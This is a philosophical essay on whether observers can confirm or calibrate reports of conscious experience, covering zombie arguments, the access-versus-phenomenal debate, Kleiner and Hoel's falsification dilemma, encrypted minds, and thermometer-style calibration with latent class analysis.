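Gertler's account establishes that if Ann has a judgement of this kind, there is an experience inside it. A sceptic will ask how she knows she has such a judgement, since her twin makes a similar movement of thought with no experience inside it. An acquaintance theorist can reply that Ann doesn't need a test to rule this out, because the experience is present to her and nothing is present to the twin. That is a fair reply on Ann's behalf, because any demand for proof has to stop somewhere. But it relies on the experience itself, which only Ann has. An observer has to tell the two cases apart by looking at the record, and on the dualist version of the account both leave the same record.

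### Taylor's diagnosis

These replies try to do without causation by bringing experience closer to the person who has it. Jessica Taylor argues in *Mental causation is not load-bearing* that the lack of causation was never the main problem. She lists three questions that trouble epiphenomenalists: why evolution produced consciousness if it has no physical effects, why reports of experience match experience, and why brain states go with the particular experiences they do. She thinks "intelligible supervenience" would answer them. Mental facts supervene on physical facts if they can't differ unless the physical facts differ too. This supervenience is intelligible if someone who understood both kinds of fact could see why the physical facts come with those mental facts.

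Taylor takes her examples from computers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one, and an engineer who knows the state of the real machine can work out the state of the simulated one. In the game Minecraft, monsters called creepers blow up buildings. Even if, strictly speaking, only the hardware causes anything, nobody who knows how it represents the game is puzzled that buildings fall down where creepers explode. Taylor thinks the same could hold for the mind if mental states are functional states, such as storing and retrieving information. It would then be no mystery that people who report remembering something usually do remember it, even if only particles have causal powers.

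She supports the diagnosis with a theory that has the opposite combination of features. Russellian monists hold that physics describes only how things are related, and that the inner natures of those things are, or give rise to, experience. On this theory experience has physical effects, because it belongs to whatever physical things are made of. But Taylor points out that there could still be a person who is physically identical to someone with normal sight but has no experience of colour. That person would describe sunsets just as everyone else does. So experience can have physical effects without explaining why colour reports match colour experiences.

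The two examples together make a good case that causation isn't what matters most. They don't show that a brute law would be useless, since people could trust barometers before they understood the weather, because they could wait and see whether a storm came. Ann's observers have no such check, so if only a brute law connects $B$ with awareness, they can't confirm it that way. If the connection is intelligible, they could work out from the record that she is aware of the tone, as the engineer works out the state of the virtual machine. This would help the laboratory as well as Ann. On the dualist version, acquaintance could not help both.

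It's another question whether anyone can have such an explanation for phenomenal consciousness. Taylor allows that finding it may take empirical discoveries as well as reasoning. Chalmers starts from the assumption that reasoning from the physical and functional facts could never reveal what an experience is like. If he is right, neuroscientists could keep finding which brain states accompany which reports without making the step from those states to the experience any less puzzling.

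## Why observation seems unable to settle the claim

People could check a barometer by comparing its readings with the storms that followed. Ann's observers can observe her brain and listen to what she says, but they have never been able to compare either with her awareness itself.

### Half of a correlation

Churchland (1999), in *Matter and Consciousness*, explains the problem of other minds as follows. People infer pain from moaning, and perception from the dodging of a snowball. Each inference relies on a generalisation that a creature behaving in this way is usually in that mental state. People can justify a generalisation such as "thunder usually comes with lightning" because they have observed both. With another creature, they can observe only the behaviour, so they can never collect the evidence that the generalisation needs. It seems to follow that nobody can justifiably believe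 in any mind but their own.

This argument supports the no-calibration reading but not the no-evidence reading. To work out how often Ann's reports are right, the laboratory would need to compare them with an independent record of what she was aware of, and it has no such record. That doesn't show that her reports are no evidence of her awareness. Someone who has heard thunder but never seen the sky doesn't know how often lightning comes with it, but he hasn't learned that the two are unconnected.

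Even a better record may not fill the empty column. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes imaginary observers who could plug themselves into another person's mental states. They would know directly that there was a pain, but not that it was somebody else's. If even this falls short of direct knowledge of another mind, Ann's observers can't be expected to have such knowledge. The entry adds that people may still know something without knowing it directly.

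An older answer is the argument from analogy. A technician at the laboratory can check the correlation in her own case by sitting in Ann's chair and noticing that she hears the tone when she says she does. She can then suppose that Ann is like her. Churchland compares this to seeing one polar bear and concluding that all bears are white. He also objects that a deaf person who reasoned this way could never justifiably believe that other people hear. Finally, he objects that the technician needs the concept of hearing to recognise that she hears the tone, and that this concept already includes general assumptions about what hearing leads people to do.

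The comparison with the bear is a bit too harsh, because one case can support a general conclusion if the things in question are all alike in the relevant way. A chemist who melts one pure sample of a new compound has good reason to expect other samples to melt at the same temperature, since chemists have learned from many other compounds that melting points don't vary between pure samples. The technician has no such background knowledge about awareness.

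Behaviourists tried to remove the need for a correlation by defining mental states in terms of behaviour. Churchland reports that they never managed to state the necessary and sufficient behaviour for even one psychological term. Saying that you hear a tone, for example, isn't necessary for hearing it, since Ann could hear the tone and keep quiet about it.

Churchland prefers to treat other minds as an explanatory hypothesis. People came to believe in atoms without seeing one next to its effects, because the hypothesis predicted and explained so much that they could see. He thinks belief in everyday psychology, with its beliefs, desires and sensations, is justified in the same way. The encyclopedia describes inference to the best explanation as arguably the most common solution among philosophers who have written on the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry mentions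 a newer suggestion, that testimony is a basic source of knowledge about other people's minds. On this view, Ann's hearers can know that she hears the tone because she tells them. That may be right, but it doesn't help researchers find out how often she is wrong.

The explanatory solution applies to Ann. If she hears the tone, that explains why she speaks just after it plays, why she stops when she puts in earplugs, and why she asks the staff to turn it up. But access to information about the tone would explain all this just as well, whatever the tone was like for her. So the success of everyday psychology is good evidence that other people have access consciousness. It is evidence of phenomenal consciousness only if the two occur together, and the zombie argument starts from the idea that they might not.

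### What conceivable zombies would show

The argument is that people can conceive of Ann's zombie twin without contradiction, that whatever people can conceive of in this way is possible, and that if the twin is possible, physicalism is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies, many philosophers accept that zombies are at least conceivable, and some accept that they are possible.

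Many critics attack the second step. Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible. *The Conceivability of Shombies* grants the step and still finds the argument inconclusive, as part of a debate about "anti-zombies". An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that is also conscious and has only physical ingredients. Zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible, because if an anti-zombie is possible, its physical make-up is enough for consciousness, and a zombie with the same make-up is impossible. Many people find both easy to imagine, so they need another reason to decide which one really makes sense.

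Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only the no-entailment reading. The earlier calculation with zombies showed that Ann's report can still be evidence that she is aware of this particular tone.

To undermine that evidence, a sceptic would have to suppose that her awareness comes and goes without any regular connection to her brain, which is a more specific possibility than a world of zombies. This is also conceivable, but being able to imagine something doesn't show how often it happens.

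The idea of zombies lends some support to the no-calibration reading. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it brings back the problem of other minds. No record counts against the hypothesis that everybody is a zombie, so an observer who gives it a low probability has some reason other than the data.

### Reports are evidence of two things at once

Even if we ignore zombies and assume that people who say they hear a tone usually do, it is difficult to say what such reports are evidence of. *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* (Phillips, 2018) credits this difficulty to Block and reviews the attempts to escape it.

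Researchers must start from cases in which a subject is plainly conscious of something and cases in which she plainly isn't, and they pick these cases by what she says and does. But if she can say that there was a tone, then information about the tone was available to her for speech and reasoning. So every clear case of phenomenal consciousness is also a case of access, and every clear case of its absence is also a case without access. It is hard to see how such cases could show whether experience can occur without access. According to what Phillips calls the access hypothesis, it can't, since a state is conscious only if its content is available, with no further processing, for a wide range of tasks such as reporting and reasoning. Block bet in 2012 that researchers would settle the dispute within a decade.

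The best-known evidence against the access hypothesis comes from an experiment by George Sperling. People glimpse a display of letters and can name only some of them. But if a cue just after the display vanishes indicates which part to report, they can name all the letters in that part. They seem to have seen every letter and forgotten most of them before they could speak. Phillips's reply to such arguments is to accept that the brain briefly stored information about all the letters, then ask why anyone should think the stored letters were conscious before the cue arrived.

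The recipe also works on more elaborate experiments. Researchers in Amsterdam showed people a set of rectangles for a quarter of a second and then, up to a second later, a cue to the position of one of them. The cue raised the number of rectangles people could remember from just under six to about ten. People were also about as good at judging their own accuracy for the extra rectangles as for the rest, and the researchers concluded that people had been conscious of the extra ones. Phillips points out that people judged only rectangles that the cue had already singled out. By the researchers' account, the cue makes an item available for report, so the ratings are not evidence about the rectangles that were never cued.

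Defenders of the access hypothesis face the same problem. Sergent and colleagues found that a cue up to 0.4 seconds after a faint stimulus made people less likely to say that they had seen nothing. They took this to mean that the cue had triggered a conscious perception after the stimulus. Someone who rejects the access hypothesis can accept all their data and say that the cue kept an existing experience from being forgotten. Ward and colleagues secretly shuffled the colours of letters that people were not attending to. Nobody noticed, although people could still judge how varied the colours were. They may have seen only the variety, or they may have seen each colour but not stored it, and so had nothing to compare with the new one.

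Some researchers hope to avoid the puzzle by doing without reports. When a person's two eyes receive different images, the person sees one image for a while and then the other. Frässle and colleagues tracked these switches by eye movements and pupil size. On Phillips's simplified account of their results, the frontal areas of the brain, which many associate with access, responded to switches only when people had to report them. But the researchers had subtracted the activity they found in a second condition, in which the picture on the screen really changed. The subtraction isolates the activity that makes one image give way to the other. If people need frontal activity to see any image at all, it would be there in both conditions and the subtraction would remove it, so the results leave open whether experience can occur without it.

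Phillips also doubts that Nick Shea's proposal to study consciousness as a natural kind avoids the puzzle. He concludes that researchers don't know whether consciousness requires access or how to find out. He adds that nobody has shown the question to be beyond empirical investigation.

Suppose Ann says "yes" on half of the occasions, and all these reports are true. On another quarter, her auditory cortex responds strongly, but she says she heard nothing. On the last quarter, it hardly responds. These same records fit two different accounts of how often she is aware of the tone. If a strong response in the auditory cortex is enough for experience, she is aware of the tone on 75% of the occasions and reports two thirds of them. If experience requires access, she is aware of it on 50% and reports them all.

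So the puzzle supports the no-calibration reading for one kind of error, the experience that goes unreported. It gives no reason to doubt her "yes", which is true on both theories. Her "no" is still evidence against her awareness on both theories, though its strength differs. It lowers the probability that she was aware from 0.75 to 0.5 on the first theory, and from 0.5 to zero on the second.

### The perfect experiment

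In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, Cohen and Dennett (2011) draw the harsher conclusion that the idea of experience without access is not a scientific hypothesis. They argue for this using an imaginary operation.

A surgeon isolates the colour areas of a patient's visual cortex so that they can no longer send signals to the parts of the brain that serve speech, memory, decision or emotion. When the patient looks at a red apple, the colour areas respond exactly as they did before the surgery. The patient recognises the apple, because information about its shape still gets through, but insists that it has no colour. Even if red used to make the patient tense, it no longer does, because becoming tense would be a way of using the colour information.

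Several theories place experience in the sensory areas themselves. Victor Lamme, for example, identifies it with recurrent processing, in which visual areas pass signals back and forth. On these theories, the patient experiences red but can't access the experience. Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against such a theory if the patient's denial doesn't. They conclude that any theory that separates experience from function can be neither confirmed nor refuted.

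Their argument supports the no-evidence reading only for experiences that have no connection with anything else the subject thinks, feels or does. If Ann reports her awareness of the tone because she has it, that awareness is connected to something she does, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Even within these limits, the argument's proponents can't use the patient's denial of seeing red to support their own view. The patient will deny seeing red if the isolated areas have no experience, and also if they have an experience that can't affect what the patient says. Since the denial is certain under both hypotheses, it favours neither. Phillips notes that it is equally unclear how anyone could confirm the contrary view, that consciousness requires function, and he recommends humility rather than taking sides.

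Cohen and Dennett consider whether the colour areas could report an experience on their own. A loudspeaker wired to them would produce no reports, because it lacks the functions needed to choose a thought and put it into words. A device with these functions probably would report colour, but Cohen and Dennett say it would have supplied what consciousness needs rather than revealed an experience that was already there. Lamme could say with equal justification that the device had revealed an existing experience.

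Researchers might be able to infer the experience without a report if they had a well-tested theory of colour experience. Physicists have a good idea of what happens at the centre of the Sun because they trust theories that they have tested elsewhere. If colour experience is recurrent processing in the colour areas, then people should not be able to see and describe colours while that processing is absent, and researchers can check this in people whose brains are intact. If the theory passed many such tests while its rivals failed, we would have some reason to apply it to the isolated areas and to believe it over the patient's report. Block hopes for something like this, a wide range of psychological and neural evidence that only one theory explains well.

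Cohen and Dennett can't consistently reply that the patient must be right. They cite an experiment in which people still claimed to see only letters after some of the letters were unexpectedly replaced with false ones, and they conclude that people overestimate what they experience. If people can overestimate their experience, they might also underestimate it.

The inference is possible in principle, but current evidence lets us infer little. Cohen and Dennett ask why recurrent processing should not be a kind of unconscious processing. As Phillips describes the dispute, both sides broadly agree that the brain holds some information in a form that it could use if attention turned to it, but disagree about whether to call that information conscious or preconscious. It's hard to see which ordinary test would show which side is right.

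Phillips also points out that the operation removes emotional reactions as well as access, while the access hypothesis is only about cognitive functions, such as reporting and reasoning. A state that made someone tense without their being able to say why would lack access but still leave traces in the record. If such experiences exist, Cohen and Dennett's argument doesn't apply to them.

### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

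The obstacles so far have concerned particular subjects or kinds of state, but Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, claim to find one in the general method of testing theories of consciousness. Such a test uses a dataset $o$ made up of internal data $o_i$ and report data $o_r$. Internal data come from something like a brain scan. Report data are usually words or button presses, but can also be eye movements if earlier work has matched them with reports.

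An inference, $\mathrm{inf}(o)$, is the experience that an experimenter ascribes to the subject on the basis of the report data. A prediction, $\mathrm{pred}(o)$, is the set of experiences that the theory allows, given the internal data. The theory fails a test when the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones:

$$\mathrm{inf}(o)\notin \mathrm{pred}(o)$$

A substitution replaces one system with another that gives the same reports but differs so much inside that the theory's predictions for the two have nothing in common. Take a theory on which Ann is aware of the tone if and only if there are feedback loops in her auditory cortex. She says "yes", the scan finds loops, and the theory passes. If a machine that answers exactly as she does but has no loops takes her place, the experimenter again infers awareness from the "yes", but the theory predicts none. Because the inference is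 the same for Ann and the machine while the predictions exclude each other, the prediction must conflict with the inference in at least one of the two cases.

The first horn of the dilemma is the case where internal data and report data are independent, meaning that it is always possible to vary one while keeping the other fixed. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the data are independent and the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, then there is a substitution for every possible report. They conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. Independence is easy to find, at least among machines. A neural network with feedback loops can be replaced by one without them that gives the same output. An earlier argument used this fact against integrated information theory, which predicts that the first network is conscious and the second is not.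 Kleiner and Hoel think that any theory that bases its predictions on what is inside a system has the same problem.

The obvious escape is to tie the predictions to the reports, and this leads to the second horn. The two kinds of data are strictly dependent if the reports fix the internal data that the theory uses, so that for some function $f$

$$o_i=f(o_r)$$

in every dataset that anyone could imagine, whatever the laws of nature are. Suppose that a theory says Ann is aware of whatever is available for her to report, and the experimenter infers that she is aware of whatever is available for her to report. The two can never disagree. Anybody who knew which reports were possible could work out the result without running the experiment. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that such a theory is either already false or unfalsifiable. They put behaviourism here and, more tentatively, global workspace theory,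 which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. That second placement is doubtful, because broadcasting is an event in the brain, and a scanner could in principle find it where there was no report, or fail to find it where there was one.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the dilemma to theories in which consciousness depends on the computation a system performs. It replaces the system's program with the shortest one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If the theory's prediction changes, there is a mismatch. If it never changes, the details of the original program made no difference and the theory is trivial.

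The easiest of the argument's assumptions to reject is that an experimenter must draw the same inference from the same words, whatever produced them. Nobody thinks that a tape recorder playing "I am aware of a faint tone" is aware of one. Kleiner and Hoel discuss a version of this reply in which only human reports count, and they object that it would rule out the behaviour of all other creatures as evidence. An octopus that seemed to be in pain could never count against a theory that implied it wasn't. They add that independence may hold within human brains too, since researchers can already disturb brain activity with magnetic pulses. The first objection is a good reason not to ignore other creatures' behaviour, but it is weaker against weighting each report by what is known about its source, as people do with witnesses.

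The theorem's conclusion also seems stronger than the proof allows. For each report, the proof shows that the inference and the prediction disagree about at least one possible system. If the theory is right about that system, the inference is wrong there, but it may still be right about Ann. "Every inference is wrong" follows only if a single possible exception is enough to make a rule such as "whoever says yes is aware" wrong. The reliability premise is much weaker, since it requires only that "yes" be more common with awareness than without it.

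The independence assumption is open to question. It implies that any internal state can go with any report, which is a lot to assume about a brain in which internal states cause reports. Kleiner and Hoel partly answer this by also proving the theorem from a weaker assumption, that the internal data can change enough to reach the nearest incompatible prediction. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) raises a different objection. It distinguishes two types of variation that both leave internal and report data independent, and argues that only one of them leads to a mismatch. A critic of a particular theory therefore still has to show that this type of variation is possible for that theory.

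Kleiner and Hoel see two ways to avoid this problem. One is a "lenient" dependence, in which reports and internal data constrain each other without either determining the other. They know of no current theory or test that has it. The other is to deny that physics is causally closed and hold that experience changes what the brain does, in ways a theory can predict.

They also explain why the dilemma does not arise for temperature. A physicist can calculate a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules and then check it with a thermometer, which responds to the temperature. In their picture of consciousness research, the physical system alone determines both the scan and the report, so nothing responds to experience. But a thermometer responds to temperature by responding to molecules, because the temperature of a gas is a matter of what its molecules are doing. If Ann's awareness were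 likewise a matter of what her brain is doing, her report could respond to it in the same way. So the contrast holds only if we already assume that awareness is something else.

Of the three readings, the dilemma supports the no-calibration one. It can't support the no-evidence reading, because its first horn refutes a theory only if we can trust at least one report.

### A mind that can be recorded but not read

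All these arguments assume that observers who have the record can at least find the report in it. Jessica Taylor cast doubt on this assumption in October 2025 with an argument about a mind that runs on encrypted data.

Some kinds of encryption let people calculate with numbers they can't read. Suppose the owner of the numbers 2 and 3 multiplies each by a secret number, 7. A helper receives 14 and 21, adds them, and sends back 35. The owner divides by 7 and gets the right answer, 5. This cipher is easy to break, but fully homomorphic encryption allows any computation on encrypted data and uses a key that nobody should be able to find in a feasible amount of time. Nobody has proved that it is secure, but cryptographers generally believe that some versions would resist even quantum computers.

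Taylor assumes that each physical state of the world comes with exactly one mental state. She then argues roughly as follows:

1. A computer that ran the right program, such as a detailed simulation of a brain, could be conscious.
2. It would still be conscious if it ran the program in encrypted form, with the key close by.
3. Moving the key a centimetre further away would make no difference, and neither would moving it a light year away in small steps.
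4. Destroying the distant key would make no difference either.
5. So there could be a conscious mind whose experiences nobody could work out, in any feasible time, from the physical state of the computer.

The thought experiment behind step 2 comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. To support the step, Taylor imagines a company that uses simulated people as workers. It would be strange if the company could get a day's work out of them by encrypting them and decrypting the finished work, without anyone having experienced the day. Step 4 assumes that what a mind experiences now can't depend on an event a light year away that it can't detect. Step 1 is probably the one most people will reject, since it rules out any view on which only living tissue can be conscious.

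Suppose Ann is a simulation of this kind, and the laboratory records every bit in the computer. She is saying "I am aware of a faint tone", but without the key, both her sentence and the simulated loudspeaker look like random noise. If the record fixes her mental state, as Taylor assumes, an observer with unlimited time could in principle work out that state from it. A real observer could study the record for a lifetime and be no surer whether she is aware of the tone.

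So a mind can be observable without being readable. The data-processing inequality still applies to encrypted Ann, but it concerns how much information a record carries and ignores the work needed to extract it. The observability premise therefore still holds, but it doesn't help here. The observers can't use the record, and they can't use the report either, because they can't find it. They are as badly off as they would be if the no-evidence reading were true, but the reason is that they lack the computing power to decrypt the record, which anyone with the key could do at once.

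An encrypted mind knows what it believes, but no feasible calculation from physics yields those beliefs. Taylor thinks that one of three things must then be true. Either no feasible calculation yields them even from everything that is real, so that mind in some sense exceeds reality, or whatever underlies physics can compute more than physics allows, or reality contains information that physics leaves out, such as facts about large-scale patterns that exist in their own right. She finds the first option the least intuitive and accepts, with some hesitation, that one of the other two holds, which would make strict physicalism false.

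Several commenters rejected this last part of the argument. One compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. An observer sees at once how a rainbow looks, and calculating that look from the state of every water droplet might be infeasible, but nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics, because the physical facts determine the look whether or not anyone can calculate it. Taylor answered that it isn't clear that the rainbow is hard to calculate, and that if it is, the same three options apply. Another commenter accepted the first option and asked why it should matter so much whether a calculation is feasible. Taylor replied that experiences presumably come from some process, and that if the process involves an enormous computation, one should be able to say where it takes place.

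The rainbow objection seems right. "Nobody could work it out" describes observers, and drawing a conclusion from it about what exists requires a further premise. Taylor's premise, that experience must come from a reasonably efficient process, is a guess. But the distinction between recording a mind and reading it doesn't depend on a premise like that.

Another objection was that the observer could examine Ann from inside the encryption. Some encryption schemes have a public key, which lets anyone encrypt new data without being able to decrypt the old. The observer could encrypt a copy of himself under the same key as Ann and let the copy examine her. The reader who proposed this later doubted that it would work for every scheme, and it fails if no public key survives. The original observer also couldn't read the copy's findings, because they would be encrypted too.

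Ordinary brains are much easier to interpret than encrypted ones. One commenter remarked, with some reason, that human brains are already encrypted in effect, since nobody can trace how they produce a conversation. But as another commenter pointed out, it helps enormously to see what goes into a brain and what comes out, and to notice when it returns to an earlier state. Encryption hides all of that. The staff who work with the flesh-and-blood Ann know when the loudspeaker plays, can hear her answer, and can compare her brain from one occasion to the next.

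## Calibrating reports when awareness cannot be checked directly

The staff who work with the flesh-and-blood Ann can hear what she says, but on the no-calibration reading they can never find out how often she is right.

The philosopher Matthias Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, quotes a version of this objection from Alvin Goldman. Suppose researchers find a brain measurement that correlates with people's reports. Goldman says the measurement can validate the reports only if it accurately measures consciousness, and he asks how anyone could establish that without relying on reports. Michel thinks this objection contains a mistake, and he uses the history of the thermometer to explain it.

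### The first thermometers

The people who made the first thermometers had nothing accurate to check them against. To learn whether a liquid expands steadily as it warms, you already need an accurate thermometer. Michel takes his account of how they solved this problem from the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang.

The earliest temperature instruments were thermoscopes, which showed that one thing was warmer than another but had no numerical scale. Experimenters checked them against touch, which they knew was often wrong but had no reason to doubt in most everyday cases. When a thermoscope agreed with touch in those cases, people could give it some of the modest trust they already had in touch.

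The thermoscope could then overrule touch in other cases. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both into a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. You can tell without an instrument that something has gone wrong, since the same water can't be both. Michel calls this assumption the principle of single value. Thermoscopes didn't contradict themselves in this way. Experimenters had started with only touch, but they had good reason to prefer thermoscopes, which did as well as touch where it seemed trustworthy and better where it plainly failed.

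Later experimenters had to choose between thermometers that disagreed. Jean-André De Luc and Henri Victor Regnault each spent a long time comparing instruments filled with air, mercury and various kinds of alcohol, in different kinds of glass. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before it, although none has a secure foundation.

### Michel's two principles

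Michel describes a typical experiment on consciousness. A shape flashes on a screen, quickly followed by a second image that makes the shape hard to see. About two thousand times, the subject says whether the shape was a square or a diamond, and then whether they saw it or guessed. Researchers can mark each answer about the shape as right or wrong, but they can't mark the answers about seeing or guessing in the same way. From the shape answers they calculate $d'$ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the subject can tell the shapes apart.

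Michel proposes to start from two principles that are usually true:

- The better people see something, in the sense of getting usable information about it, the more likely they are to be conscious of it.
- People can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

The principle about seeing well is some reason to trust $d'$. If a large picture of a squirrel appears every few seconds and someone presses a button each time, $d'$ is surely a better guide to their awareness of squirrels than an unrelated measure, such as how fast their fingernails grow. The principle about telling is a reason to distrust $d'$ when people perform well but deny seeing anything, as in blindsight. If some way of collecting reports matches $d'$ in the easy cases and also takes people's denials into account, researchers can reasonably prefer it to $d'$, much as experimenters preferred thermoscopes to touch.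 Michel claims only that nothing about consciousness makes this work impossible, not that anyone has finished it.

Researchers can also calibrate a procedure by modelling how it works. Michel's example is a 2010 experiment by Fleming and Dolan, in which people judged whether a string of letters was a word and then bet either £5 or 50 pence that they were right. If people dislike losing money, they may make the small bet even when they saw the word quite well, and their bets will understate their awareness. Fleming and Dolan calculated how people of a given accuracy would bet if they weighed gains and losses equally, and if they weighed losses more heavily. The actual bets closely followed the loss-averse model. Other researchers later designed bets without losses.

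This improved the method, but the researchers could look up whether each string was a word. They compared people's bets with their accuracy, which others can check. The model did not address how closely willingness to bet follows experience.

Michel also argues that some errors, such as pressing the wrong button by accident, need no model because they cancel out over many trials. That is true of errors that are as likely to raise a measurement as to lower it, but wrong yes-or-no answers need not cancel out. Suppose Ann is aware of the tone on 10% of trials and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. She will answer "yes" on 9% of trials because she is aware and on another 9% by mistake, so she will seem to be aware nearly twice as often as she is. More trials will only make the wrong figure more precise. The staff could correct it if they knew her error rates.

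### Estimating error rates from three measures

Statisticians use latent class analysis for such problems. Medical researchers use it to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when they have no perfect test for comparison. The example here uses invented numbers.

Let $p$ be the proportion of occasions on which Ann is aware of the tone. Let $h$ be her hit rate, the frequency with which she says "yes" when she is aware, and $f$ her false-alarm rate, the frequency with which she says "yes" when she isn't. The staff observe only how often she says "yes":

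$$m=ph+(1-p)f$$

This single equation has three unknowns, so a report rate of 50% fits two of the cases described earlier equally well: $p=0.5$, $h=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, or $p=0.2$, $h=0.9$ and $f=0.4$.

Suppose the staff also note whether Ann's auditory cortex responds strongly and whether her pupils widen. Each new measure adds its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, bringing the number of unknowns to seven. But the staff can now observe seven frequencies: how often each measure is positive, how often each pair is positive together, and how often all three are.

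The method assumes that the measures err independently. Once we know whether Ann is aware on a given occasion, knowing the state of her pupils should not help us predict what she will say. Any tendency for the measures to agree must then come from the hidden state.

Let each measure be positive half the time. If they had nothing to do with one another, each pair would be positive together on 25% of occasions. Suppose the staff find 37% for report and cortex, 33% for report and pupils, and 31% for cortex and pupils. The excesses over chance are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. If $d$ stands for a measure's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, the excess for any two measures is $p(1-p)$ times the product of their $d$ values. It follows that

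$$p(1-p)\,d_{\text{report}}^2=\frac{0.12\times 0.08}{0.06}=0.16$$

The combination of $p=0.5$, $h=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ gives this value, since $0.25\times 0.8^2=0.16$. The rival combination with $p=0.2$ gives $0.16\times 0.5^2=0.04$, so the staff can reject it.

The staff can't yet be sure of $p$. A prevalence of 0.4 would also fit the pairs if Ann's hit rate were 99% and her false-alarm rate 17%, with suitable rates for the other two measures. But all three measures would then be positive together on about 26.5% of occasions, compared with 25.5% if the prevalence were 0.5. If the staff find 25.5%, they can conclude, without checking any measure against Ann's awareness, that the hit and false-alarm rates are 90% and 10% for her reports, 80% and 20% for the cortex, and 70% and 30% for the pupils.

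One ambiguity remains, because the method finds two groups of occasions but doesn't label them. The same frequencies would arise if Ann said "yes" on 10% of the occasions when she was aware and 90% of those when she wasn't. To choose between the labels, the staff have to assume that she says "yes" more often when she is aware. This is just the reliability premise. So anyone who accepts that weak premise, along with independence, can get precise error rates from the data. (There are exceptions. If the pupils had no connection with the hidden state, for example, they would contribute nothing and the other rates would stay undetermined.)

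### What the hidden state might be

The result is reliable only if the assumption of independence holds. Suppose the staff replace the cortical measure with a bet, and Ann always bets high when she has said "yes" and low when she hasn't. The bet only repeats her report, but the calculation treats their perfect agreement as evidence of accuracy. It gives her report a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, although the true rates are still 90% and 10%.

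More measures can expose some of these mistakes. Four measures give fifteen frequencies and only nine unknowns, so the staff may find that no set of error rates fits the frequencies. But an influence that pushed all the measures in the same direction could still be mistaken for the hidden state.

Even if the errors are independent, the hidden state that all three measures respond to might be access rather than awareness. Suppose that she has access on half of the occasions and is always aware of the tone then, but is aware of it on half of the remaining occasions too. The staff would see the same seven frequencies and calculate the same hit rate of 90%. But as a measure of awareness, her report would have a hit rate of only 63%, because she would usually deny the experiences to which she had no access.

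In metrology, the problem of coordination is the question of whether a procedure measures what its users intend. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel argues that researchers who ignore this problem are left with ambiguous reports. His example is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which subjects rate how clearly they experienced a stimulus. Researchers can use latent class analysis to estimate how well their measures track some common state, but they need other evidence to identify that state.

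### Shea's natural kinds

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, proposes getting that evidence by treating phenomenal consciousness as a natural kind. Instances of a natural kind share features for some underlying reason, so we can use some instances to make predictions about others. Biologists, for example, first identified genes by the patterns in which traits pass from parents to children. After they discovered that genes are stretches of DNA, they could identify genes even where those patterns were missing.

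Researchers would begin with the usual signs of experience, such as reports, deliberate choices and later memories, and treat them all as fallible. Shea's opponents may object that these signs all depend on access, so that no test derived from them could ever justify saying that someone had an experience without access. Shea answers with an example of consistent beliefs in which such a test does overrule access. His percentages give these figures for 1,000 cases:

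| Access | New test | Cases | Conscious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Positive | 386 | 350 |
| Present | Negative | 10 | 1 |
| Absent | Positive | 44 | 40 |
| Absent | Negative | 560 | 10 |

Access is a good sign of consciousness here. About 89% of the cases with access are conscious, compared with 8% of those without. But among cases without access where the new test is positive, 91% are conscious. So researchers could start by trusting access and later overrule it in unusual cases without contradicting themselves. They would still need a way to fill in the last column.

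Shea would collect many tests whose results tend to go along with reported experience and see which results vary together. In one test, a tone is followed by a puff of air to the eye. If the tone stops shortly before the puff, people seem to learn to blink at the tone only if they can report that it predicts the puff. If the tone is still playing when the puff arrives, they can learn without being able to report this. In another test, a word such as "frigid" is flashed briefly, and people then have to complete "fri" with a different word. When they consciously saw "frigid", they can avoid it, but when they didn't, they tend to give it anyway.

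If all the tests depend on one mechanism, which makes information widely available in the brain, Shea would conclude that experience and access always occur together. He thought this outcome more likely in 2012. But researchers might find another mechanism, perhaps local feedback in the sensory areas, that normally triggers wide availability but sometimes occurs without it. That would be some evidence of experience without access.

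This evidence would not be conclusive, since the local feedback might be an unconscious event that leads to experience. Shea replies that our concept of experience refers to whatever makes our everyday inferences about experience succeed. People know many ways to stop a pain, including codeine, acupuncture and deep breathing, and he finds it implausible that all of them work only by removing access. If some work by stopping the local feedback, "pain" refers at least partly to that feedback.

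This may be right about the word "pain", but it doesn't answer a patient who wants to know whether local feedback hurts. For someone with this question, Shea suggests finding out which mechanism directly triggers people's thoughts about their own experience. That would be useful evidence, but someone who thinks the local feedback is unconscious can reply that unconscious events often trigger thoughts.

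### Correcting a report

The philosopher Andy Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel that researchers can detect mistaken reports, but doubts that Michel has answered the sceptics. In the lukewarm bucket, one sensation of touch discredits another, but reports of experience rarely contradict each other like that. Ann can be aware of one tone and not the next, so a "yes" followed by a "no" isn't a sign of error. Some sceptics also think researchers trust measures like $d'$ only because they correlated with introspection in the first place, and don't see how such measures could then show introspection to be wrong.

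In Mckilliam's version of the example, one bucket of water feels cold and another feels warm, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The sensations don't contradict each other, since the buckets might really differ in temperature. Still, touch and thermometers agree so often that they are probably responding to the same thing. If nobody can find a fault in the thermometer readings, the best explanation is that touch was wrong, even though people first came to trust thermometers because they agreed with touch.

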